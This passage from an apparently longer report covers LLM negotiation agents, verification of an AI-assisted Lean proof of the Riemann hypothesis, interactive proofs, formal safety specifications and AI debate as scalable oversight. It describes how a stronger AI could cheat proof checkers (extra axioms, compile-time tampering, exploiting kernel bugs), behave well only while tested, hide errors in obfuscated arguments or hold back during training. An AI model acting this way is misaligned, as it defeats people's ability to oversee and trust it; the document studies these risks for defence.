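Weaker agents also revealed their budgets and overspent them. Zhu and colleagues told the buyers' agents not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but many did so when a seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers then quoted prices close to the budget, and some buyers with generous budgets paid more than the list price. The smallest model in the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for the stronger models. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to $900.

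Newer models show a similar pattern when they come from the same company, but not when they come from different ones. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within a company, the more capable model got the better terms. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer kept 37.9% of the gains from the deal, and a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 35.2%. Between companies, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% as a seller against other companies' top models, while Google's best model kept 48%. A customer who picks an agent by its benchmark scores may therefore get a poor negotiator.

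General ability did protect against the worst mistakes. In 19.2% of negotiations between the least capable models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. The figure fell to 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the most capable.

### Patience as a substitute for skill

Bargaining also gives a weaker agent an advantage that it can have regardless of its skill. In the standard model of haggling, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and every round of delay makes the money worth less to them. Say it keeps a fraction δ₁ of its value per round for the player who proposes first, and δ₂ for the other. If both play perfectly, they agree at once and the first proposer gets:

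share = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

If a deal loses 10% of its value to each player with every round of delay, the player who proposes first gets 53%. If the other player loses 20% per round instead, the first proposer's share rises to 71%. The two players are equally skilled, and the increase comes entirely from the fact that the other player loses more by waiting.

Among the factors that Liang and Xu's experiment varied, the patience figures in the agents' prompts explained 90% of the variation in how the agents split the gains. A company can instruct its agent to act as if delay were less costly than it really is. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that instructions made little difference, because asking an agent to be tough doesn't give it a reason to wait. The experiment's prompts presented each side's patience to both agents as fact, whereas an opponent in a real market could disbelieve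 a claim to be in no hurry.

A firm limit works in a similar way. A seller who refuses anything below $30 can't end up worse off than with no sale, however clever the buyer is. But the limit doesn't help the seller get more than $30, and a buyer who discovers it can offer $31.

### Why the loser doesn't look for protection

People protect themselves when they expect the savings to be worth the effort, so someone who thinks they are losing nothing won't bother. A weaker chess player can see the result and ask for a bigger head start next time. The people with Haiku in the office market had no such signal and presumably would have kept using it.

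They would probably not have learned this from experience alone. Participants in the real market took part in about five deals each, counting both purchases and sales. Even with 782 deals, Anthropic's estimate of the sellers' advantage was $2.68 with a margin of error of roughly $2.40 either way, judging from the published p-value. A person with five deals and no second market to compare them with could not detect a difference of that size.

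Competition between providers may not help much either. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares hiring AI agents to buying used cars without being able to tell good ones from bad. Customers see only what a provider advertises about its agent. Testing the agent properly is expensive, and the provider can switch to a cheaper model the following week without changing the advertisement. A provider that invests in a better agent can't charge more for it, so worse agents tend to drive out better ones.

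### What could reveal a loss

The simplest remedy is a public record of prices. Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage because 161 items sold at least twice across the four markets. Real second-hand goods rarely sell twice in a week, but a platform could pool thousands of similar sales and list the model behind each agent, so customers could also see which agents get poor prices. Stanford HAI quotes Jiaxin Pei, one of Zhu's co-authors, as wanting companies to be more open about their use of AI. Records can also expose harms other than poor prices. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace for AI agents, logs the ownership and condition of goods along with every message and action, so researchers can trace an agent's failure to the deals it affected. But whoever runs the marketplace also holds the records, and if that is the stronger side, customers would need an outside auditor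 or their own copies.

A second agent could check a deal before it becomes final. A few lines of ordinary software can do part of this by rejecting contracts that lose money or break a budget, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. Such a check would have blocked the $900 iPhone deal, but it would have allowed the $38 bike deal if the owner's minimum was $30. To recognize $38 as a bad price, the second agent has to know what similar bikes sell for, and it must not work for the other side.

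A neutral adviser that serves both sides is less useful for this purpose. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the pairs, an AI then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. They did so 87% of the time, and were more satisfied with the final agreement than pairs who got no proposal. But the proposals mostly added other terms and rarely changed the price. A party that has already won a good price can refuse to give it up. So people may feel better about a deal without recovering anything they lost in the bargaining.

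Fixed prices would remove haggling, so a buyer with Haiku would pay the same as a buyer with Opus, without having to know that one of the agents is weaker. But some worthwhile sales wouldn't happen, for instance when the price is $40 and the only interested buyer would pay $35. A stronger agent would also keep its other advantages, such as knowing what price to set and spotting the best offers first.

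## Checking a stronger system's proof

The mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the points where the function equals zero), which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros except those at −2, −4, −6 and so on lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers.

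The proof fills 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading it nonstop at ten seconds a line would take more than five years. Yet *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day, when few people, if any, understood the whole argument. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and Mathlib is its main library of established mathematics.

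### What the checker does

A proof in a mathematics journal skips most steps because readers can fill them in. Lean turns a proof into a complete record of every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that record. Suppose one step uses the theorem that the square of an even number is even to conclude that 100 is even. The record has to name the theorem and the number 10, and supply a proof that 10 is even. The kernel looks up what the theorem requires, confirms that the supplied proof shows that 10 is even, and accepts the conclusion. If anything is missing, it stops with an error.

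For Alpöge's proof, the kernel has to do this for about 1.5 million definitions and theorems. The check doesn't require understanding why the argument works or knowing how anyone found it. Lean also includes much software that helps authors find steps, but errors in that software don't make the check less reliable, because the kernel checks whatever the software produces.

Checking the proof took little time compared with the long human effort that had gone into the problem. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker went through the 62-gigabyte record in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A faster one took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Similarly, checking the factors of a large number takes much less computation than finding them.

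### What people still have to trust

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the official Lean Language Reference, recommends different checks for honest and malicious authors. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for the strictest checks. To pass off a false proof, a stronger system could try to cheat in several places.

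One thing to check is the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add an axiom, so a dishonest author could add the Riemann hypothesis itself and then prove it in one line. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran this check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Mathematicians routinely rely on the principles behind these axioms. One of these axioms allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

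People also have to check the statement, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement they had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

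The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib contained a formal statement of it long before there was a proof to fit it to. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it. The statement is one line long: if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no proper value there, but Lean assigns it one.) A submitted proof could still change what "zeta" or some other symbol means, so the checkers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

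A Lean file can also run arbitrary code on the computer that compiles it, so a malicious proof could tamper with its own checker. To prevent this, people compiled the proof, exported it as plain data and ran the checkers on that data. The weaker side kept control of the environment where the check ran.

That leaves the kernel, which is software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. The official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, a separate checker by Chris Bailey. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. The official kernel failed to inspect part of an expression,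 while nanoda inspected that part but failed to check a name in it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after someone reported the kernel bug, and nanoda had been fixed a week before that.

Checking with several kernels may therefore add less than it seems to. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who develops a rival proof assistant, remarks that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past the main kernel. Better evidence for independent checkers came within days. De Moura reports that a researcher at OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in the official kernel, and that nanoda caught every one that turned up. But the AI only had to find bugs in the official kernel, not fool a second checker as well. Lean's checkers are public, so a strong AI could practise against all of them offline for as long as it liked,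 as the Go attacker did against its frozen copy of KataGo.

A checker with no bugs would give such an attacker no bugs to exploit. In the summer of 2026, Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, set out to build such a checker, called con-leche. Claude wrote it under heavy supervision, and it comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this guarantee still assumes that set theory is free of contradictions and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program works correctly. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner's team translated con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm.

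Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). But if Claude did try to cheat, con-leche's acceptance of the proof would be weak evidence on its own, because Claude helped produce both the proof and the checker. Sutherland and Rubinstein also ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The stronger independent evidence is that nanoda also accepted the proof, and that dozens of people compiled the files themselves and got the same exported record.

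### A shorter proof

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Volunteers had already tried to trim the original by deleting unused code, but they could remove about 8% at most, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to Jay's *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (2026).

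Far more people can check the shorter proof. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a high-end cloud machine, whereas the shorter version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory. Rubinstein also ran the shorter version through all six kernels that come with Lean, and every one accepted it. Two of these, con-leche and its Rust translation, couldn't process the original in the versions that came with Lean at the time, because it used a feature they didn't support. The shorter proof reworks the same argument, so it is only weak additional evidence that the theorem is true. It is more useful as a safeguard against mistakes in the checking, although there was little doubt about the checking by then.

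Neither version gives people much understanding. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a text nobody can understand shouldn't count as a proof, because a proof has to give people insight. That may be a good reason to want a better proof, but it doesn't make the theorem any less certain. The case is encouraging for a weaker agent that wants to verify a stronger system's claims, because the check worked before anyone had followed the argument. The agent has to accept that checking an answer this way won't teach it how to find the next one.

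### Questioning a prover

Whoever submits a Lean proof has to write it out in full, but some true claims have no known proof short enough to write out. For example, a proof that White can force a win from a difficult chess position may have to cover every reply Black could make, then every reply to White's next move, and so on.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced another approach in the 1980s, the interactive proof. The weak party, the verifier, has limited time but can toss coins and question the strong party, the prover, which has unlimited computing power and may lie. If a claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier of it. If the claim is false, the verifier will almost certainly reject it, whatever the prover does.

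The best-known example is Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan's sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check the sum of a huge number of values without adding them up. The protocol reduces the claim to "a single evaluation at a randomly chosen point" (*Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck*, 2026).

For example, suppose the prover claims that the values of the polynomial g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3y add up to 10 over the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1. All the arithmetic is done modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The verifier could check this claim directly by adding 0, 3, 1 and 6. A polynomial with 100 variables would require adding 2^100 values, far too many for any computer, but the protocol would need only 100 rounds.

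In the first round, the prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and keeps x as a variable. This gives x + (3x + 3), so the prover sends 4x + 3. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 3 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 10. But the prover could have made up a polynomial that passes this test. So the verifier picks a random x between 0 and 96, say 5, and works out that 4 × 5 + 3 = 23. The prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23, which is a claim of the same kind with one variable fewer.

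In the second round, the prover sends g(5, y), which is 13y + 5. The verifier gets 5 for y = 0 and 18 for y = 1, which add up to 23 as they should. It then picks y at random, say 11, and the prover's polynomial gives 148, or 51 modulo 97. No variables remain, so the verifier can calculate g(5, 11) itself. It also gets 51, so it accepts.

If the prover instead claims that the sum is 12, it can't send 4x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. It has to send a different straight line, such as 4x + 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and this is also true modulo a prime number like 97. So any false line gives the right value for at most one of the 97 choices of x. For any other choice, the prover has to defend a false number in the second round, where it again has at most one chance in 97 of escaping detection. Otherwise, the verifier catches the lie with its own calculation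 at the end. The chance of cheating successfully is at most 2/97, or about 2%.

The table also shows a prover that knows in advance that the verifier will pick x = 5.

| | Honest prover | Dishonest prover | Dishonest prover that knows x will be 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| First polynomial | 4x + 3 | 4x + 4 | 90x + 58 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 58 + 51 = 12 |
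| Its value at x = 5 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Second polynomial | 13y + 5 | 14y + 5 | 13y + 5 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 18 = 23 | 5 + 19 = 24 | 5 + 18 = 23 |
| Its value at y = 11 | 51 | 62 | 51 |
| Verifier's own g(5, 11) | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Outcome | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts a false claim |

The informed prover chooses a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12 and which passes through the correct value, 23, at x = 5. It can answer honestly from then on, because the claim left to check is true. The verifier's choice must stay secret only until the prover has sent its polynomial, just as a player in matching pennies can show their coin once the opponent's coin is down.

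A prover that can reset the verifier doesn't need to know the choice in advance. With a 2% chance per attempt, it would succeed after about 49 attempts on average, and the verifier would remember only the last one. A larger prime solves this problem. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), which proves the protocol sound in a proof assistant, shows that the chance of successful cheating is at most the number of variables times the polynomial's degree, divided by the size of the number system. The degree here can be the highest power of any single variable, which is 1 in the example. Modulo the prime 2^61 − 1, the chance in the example falls below one in 10^18, so even a billion resets would hardly help.

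### How far interactive proofs reach

Many problems can be turned into sums, including counting the solutions of a logical formula. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B and "not A" becomes 1 − A, which turns the formula into a polynomial. Adding up the polynomial's values over all combinations of 0 and 1 gives the number of ways to make the formula true. An ordinary written proof that a formula has exactly a billion solutions might have to list them all and rule out every other combination. With sum-check, the prover can prove the same count by sending one short message per variable.

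In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a prover can convince a verifier by interactive proof, where the verifier's time may grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. The two classes are therefore the same. They include the problem of determining who wins from a given chess position on a board of any size, if the rules suitably limit the number of moves. A player with unlimited computing power could therefore convince an amateur with a laptop that White wins, without the amateur having to check every variation.

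This result depends on randomness. If the verifier's questions weren't random, the prover could predict them all and write out the conversation beforehand, so the exchange could prove nothing more than a short written proof could. Even with randomness, no single prover, however powerful, can convince such a verifier about problems outside PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed soon afterwards that two provers who can't communicate can go further, because the verifier can compare their answers.

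Shamir's protocol isn't practical, because even an honest prover may need exponential time to answer the questions, including when the original problem is easy. No real AI could act as the prover for large problems. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum found a protocol in which the prover does only moderately more work than the computation itself requires. They treat a computation as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each layer does simple arithmetic on the results of the one below. The prover begins with a claim about the output. Each run of sum-check turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has. The verifier's work depends mainly on the size of the input and the number of layers, and hardly at all on the width of the layers. The protocol therefore saves the verifier the most work on computations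 that do many things in parallel, and little on those that consist of one long chain of steps.

Later research reduced the prover's work further. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) uses sum-check as its main tool and, for circuits with a regular enough layout, cuts the prover's work to a constant multiple of the work needed to run the circuit. Neural networks, like these circuits, are built in layers, and in *SafetyNets* (2017) Ghodsi, Gu and Garg used an interactive proof to check that an untrusted cloud provider had run a neural network correctly. This could let a customer catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. But the proof would establish only that the network gave a certain answer, which could still be wrong.

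Quantum computers can also prove their results to ordinary ones. Shamir's theorem already covers the problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently, but its protocol needs a prover far more powerful than a quantum computer. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev found a protocol in which a quantum computer can be the prover and the verifier needs no quantum equipment. The verifier sends the quantum computer a function and keeps a secret key to it. The quantum computer computes the function and reports the output, which commits it to the state of its quantum bits without knowing which of two kinds of measurement the verifier wants. The key then lets the verifier decode the measurement results. Sum-check works against a prover of unlimited power, but Mahadev's protocol assumes that even a quantum computer can't quickly solve a problem called learning with errors.

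### From theorems to safe plans

All these methods certify a precise statement, which somebody has to write and check is the right one. For the Riemann hypothesis, this check meant reading one line and trusting Mathlib's definitions. Checking the statement can be much harder, even in pure mathematics. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers that year. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

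A correct formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying text is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, doesn't correspond to the company's written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, as a faithful translation would require. This is less worrying for the Riemann hypothesis, where the verified theorem is a statement that people had agreed on beforehand, so the Lean proof doesn't need to follow anyone's prose. But people normally describe what they want from an AI in prose, and if a perfect translator is impossible for mathematics, one is unlikely to exist for instructions about the world.

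There is no agreed way to state "this plan is safe" formally. Suppose a city asks an AI for a plan to run its water supply and demands a proof that the plan is safe. Engineers might define "safe" as keeping the chlorine at every tap within legal limits. The AI could prove that its plan meets this definition even if the plan would cut off a hospital's water for a week, because the definition doesn't cover supply. The engineers could add a requirement about supply, but only if they thought of that risk.

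Errors in a definition of safety are also harder to notice than the error in the Fermat example. The Fermat statement was too strong, so any attempt to prove it would have failed and somebody would have found out why. A definition of safety that leaves something out is too weak, which makes it easier to prove that a plan meets it. The kernel accepts the proof, and nothing draws attention to the omission. A stronger system that searches for the plan that needs the fewest resources and has a valid proof may well find one that exploits the omission, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

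Some researchers nevertheless see formal safety specifications as the best hope for controlling very capable AI. The alternative is mostly testing, and a system that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people could let an untrusted AI find the safety proofs, since a simple program can check them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification within the model. The specification could rule out particular disasters without capturing everything people value, for instance by capping the dose that an insulin pump can deliver. If the model includes uncertainty, the proof can give an upper limit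 on the probability of harm.

Critics reply that the hard part is building an accurate model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to symbols and holds for the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. Nobody has a model of the human body that could prove a new molecule harmless, let alone a model of how a society would react to a new technology. Errors in a model can also make any probability limit derived from it wrong. A powerful optimiser is especially likely to find those errors, because plans that score unusually well in a model are often the ones the model gets wrong. If an AI writes the model too, people face thousands of lines of unchecked definitions, this time without centuries of mathematics to compare them with.

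The critics are probably right about plans for whole cities or societies, at least for now. The case for formal specifications is much stronger for software, because people can describe a program exactly. For example, Con-leche's specification, that it never accepts a false theorem, is short and is just what its users want. In July 2026 Breitner had only a rough idea for such a checker, and by mid-October Lean came with a finished one, so AI has made this kind of proof much easier to produce. A weaker side could ask for similar proofs about the sandbox that confines an AI, or about the program that decides which files the AI may open. The weaker side would still have to trust the compiler and the hardware. And people can't yet write a specification for most of what they want from a stronger system, such as good research or sound advice, so they have to judge its arguments instead.

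## A weak judge of stronger AIs: debate and chains of overseers

Suppose a government asks an AI for a long report on whether to change its vaccination schedule. No proof checker can verify the report, and the officials who read it may not understand the science. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, calls this the problem of scalable oversight, where people want to reward an AI for good work that they can neither do nor check themselves. They could ask another AI to help check the work, but they may have no more reason to trust that AI.

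Debate is an attempt to get useful help from untrusted AIs by setting them against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs, both trained to win, take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The method relies on a lie being harder to defend than to expose. People now use the word "debate" for several designs. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, another FAR.AI talk, describes the basic one, in which the judge has to choose between two answers.

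### One disputed number

Say a new hospital has a budget of $85 million for its first year, and a city councillor wants to know whether this will cover the running costs. The plans are 2,000 pages long, and the councillor has time to read only one page. Debater A answers yes and debater B answers no.

1. A puts the total cost at $80 million: $50 million for staff, $20 million for medicines and supplies, and $10 million for the building.
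2. B accepts the figures for supplies and the building but puts staff at $56 million, which would bring the total to $86 million.
3. A breaks its staff figure down into 500 nurses at $60,000 each and 100 doctors at $200,000 each.
4. B accepts everything except the number of nurses, which it puts at 600, and refers the councillor to a staffing table on page 212.
5. The councillor opens page 212, finds 600 nurses and rules for B.

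The councillor doesn't have to add up the budget or know what a hospital needs. If A's total is wrong, at least one of the figures behind it must be wrong, and B can win by pointing to it. If B disputes a correct figure, A can defend it in the same way, down to the page where it appears. When every claim splits into ten smaller ones, six rounds are enough to get from the main claim to any one of a million facts. But the councillor accepts every undisputed figure without checking it, so the method fails if both AIs agree on a false one.

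Irving, Christiano and Amodei also worked out which problems a judge with limited time could settle if two debaters played perfectly. By reading a single written argument, such a judge can settle the problems in a class called NP, roughly those where a yes answer has a short proof. With debate, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs reach with one prover and random questions. For example, the judge can find out whether White can force a win from a chess position by having one debater play White and the other Black, and seeing who wins. Unlike sum-check, debate doesn't require anyone to turn the question into polynomials, so it might also work for questions about hospitals.

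Real debaters will fall short of this ideal because perfect play can take unlimited computing power. The theorem also shows only that honesty is always a winning strategy, not that it is the only one, so training may settle on a different strategy.

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of each picture. The two debaters saw the whole picture, named different digits and took turns revealing pixels to support their answers. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from pixels that the debaters had picked.

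### When nobody can find the mistake

In the hospital example, B knew which number was wrong. Beth Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and reported in 2020 that an honest debater often doesn't know where the mistake is. A dishonest debater can give an argument with so many steps that the honest one is sure it contains a mistake but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

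For example, let N be the product of two 300-digit primes, and suppose A claims that N is itself prime. B can run a quick test that shows N isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. A now argues that a composite number must have a factor no larger than its square root, that N has none in the lower half of that range, and that it has none in the upper half. One of the last two claims is false, but B can do little better than guess which. When B picks a half to dispute, A splits it again, and so on. After 20 guesses, B's chance of having been right every time is roughly one in a million, and the remaining range is still far too large to search. After a single wrong guess, B is disputing a true claim and will lose. A can argue this way without knowing where the factor is either.

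B could solve this problem by showing the judge the quick test, but many real questions have no such shortcut. An experienced engineer may be certain that a design will fail without being able to say which of the 500 calculations supporting it is wrong. The judge then has no good rule for deciding who wins. If debaters lose whenever they can't locate a mistake, liars will hide mistakes in long arguments. But if debaters can win just by insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, nobody can win with a long, correct argument.

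Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach something the judge can check.

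The estimator doesn't have to find the mistake. In the example, it knows that exactly one half of the range contains a factor, so it gives each half a 50% chance of containing none. These estimates don't support A's conclusion, which requires that neither half contain a factor. To win, A would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but A doesn't know where the factor is and can only guess. The trick works only if B has to commit to one half, which the new rules no longer require.

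The new rules make it harder for some honest provers to win. Suppose a true conclusion depends on a million steps, all of which have to be right. A dishonest estimator could give each step a 99.9999% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, those estimates imply only a 37% chance that the conclusion is true, yet none of them is far enough off for the prover to win by challenging it. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their steps. An argument with several independent lines of evidence is more likely to qualify than a long chain.

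In a forum comment, Irving adds the requirement that the prover must know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Otherwise, a prover could use the kind of algebra behind sum-check to rewrite a problem so that any argument appeared to have plenty of independent evidence.

It is still unclear whether obfuscated arguments are common in practice. Irving thinks the experiments since 2018 have been too small, in various ways, to detect the problem, and hopes for more debates with human participants and for questions that test it directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) say that obfuscated arguments must be solved before debate could make a very capable AI safe. They also require good human input and some assurance that training explores enough of the AI's possible strategies that it can't get away with holding back.

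### Judges who haven't read the story

The results that made debate look promising came from reading comprehension tests. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue over questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotes were real. Human judges got 88% of the questions right with the debate and 60% without it, while model judges got 76% and 48%.

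Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. When one AI, called a consultant, argued without an opponent for an answer that was wrong half the time, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. The gain in debate therefore came from having an opponent.

Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and pictures in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using judge models weaker than the debaters. On every kind of task, debate beat a single consultant who was assigned a side at random. But it clearly beat a judge with no help only when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Debate suits that kind of information gap because one accurate quote can settle the question, while a judge who can't follow a physics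 argument has nothing similar to look up.

Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the AI choose which answer to argue for, as it normally would. Judges then did somewhat better with a single consultant than with a debate. The consultant usually picked the right answer, so a judge could do well just by agreeing with it.

### Judges who trust the machine

Outside such experiments, judges usually know which answer the AI prefers, and they tend to assume the AI is competent. People favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias) and tend to accept a machine's answers too readily (automation bias).

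*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 192 people and questions that were hard for non-specialists. Participants could discuss each question with a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants first had to read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but it brought no overall advantage, perhaps because it also led some of them to doubt correct answers.

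In a second experiment, people researched the model's answers online. Some also got guidance from GPT-4 on how to check the claims in those answers. After their research, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and the guidance gave no overall advantage.

Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022. People who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The participants could have gained part of their advantage simply by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. This strategy doesn't involve judging the model,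 and it will stop working as models learn the things that only people know now.

Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare every oversight method with simply deferring to the AI. In their first experiment, someone who always copied GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Many teams of people and machines fail this kind of test. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Deference is a poor safeguard, though, because the judge accepts every wrong answer the model gives, and a deceptive model could save its wrong answers for the questions that matter most.

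### Letting the experts settle it

If a judge can't follow a dispute between experts, the experts could try to resolve it themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two pairs of AI consultants: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from three expert-level tests, and the researchers kept only the 620 cases where the two consultants disagreed and one was right.

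In the debates, each consultant had to defend its original answer for up to five turns. In the alternative, which Jiang and colleagues call disagreement resolution, both consultants tried to find the truth. At each turn they looked for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depended on, and each could then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge read the discussion and gave a final answer.

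| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better consultant | 64.6% |

Debate did badly here. One of the two consultants was always right, so a judge who picked one of their answers at random would have scored 50%. Resolving the disagreement worked better in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and consultants. It still did slightly worse than always trusting the better consultant, although a judge wouldn't necessarily know which consultant was better.

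The judges contributed very little. In both pairs, the consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, then accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The consultants agreed on the wrong answer in roughly a third of all cases. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway and changed its answer in 86% of its turns, often from right to wrong, so Claude largely determined how well the two did together.

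Jiang and colleagues assume honest consultants and point out that neither method protects against a dishonest one. Their theory explains why the weakest judges benefit most. A judge with no ability can only guess between two conflicting answers, so it does better if competent and reasonably self-aware consultants agree before it has to choose. But a judge that can follow the dispute learns something from it. With stronger judges, debate did better by about three percentage points.

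### Looking for sabotage

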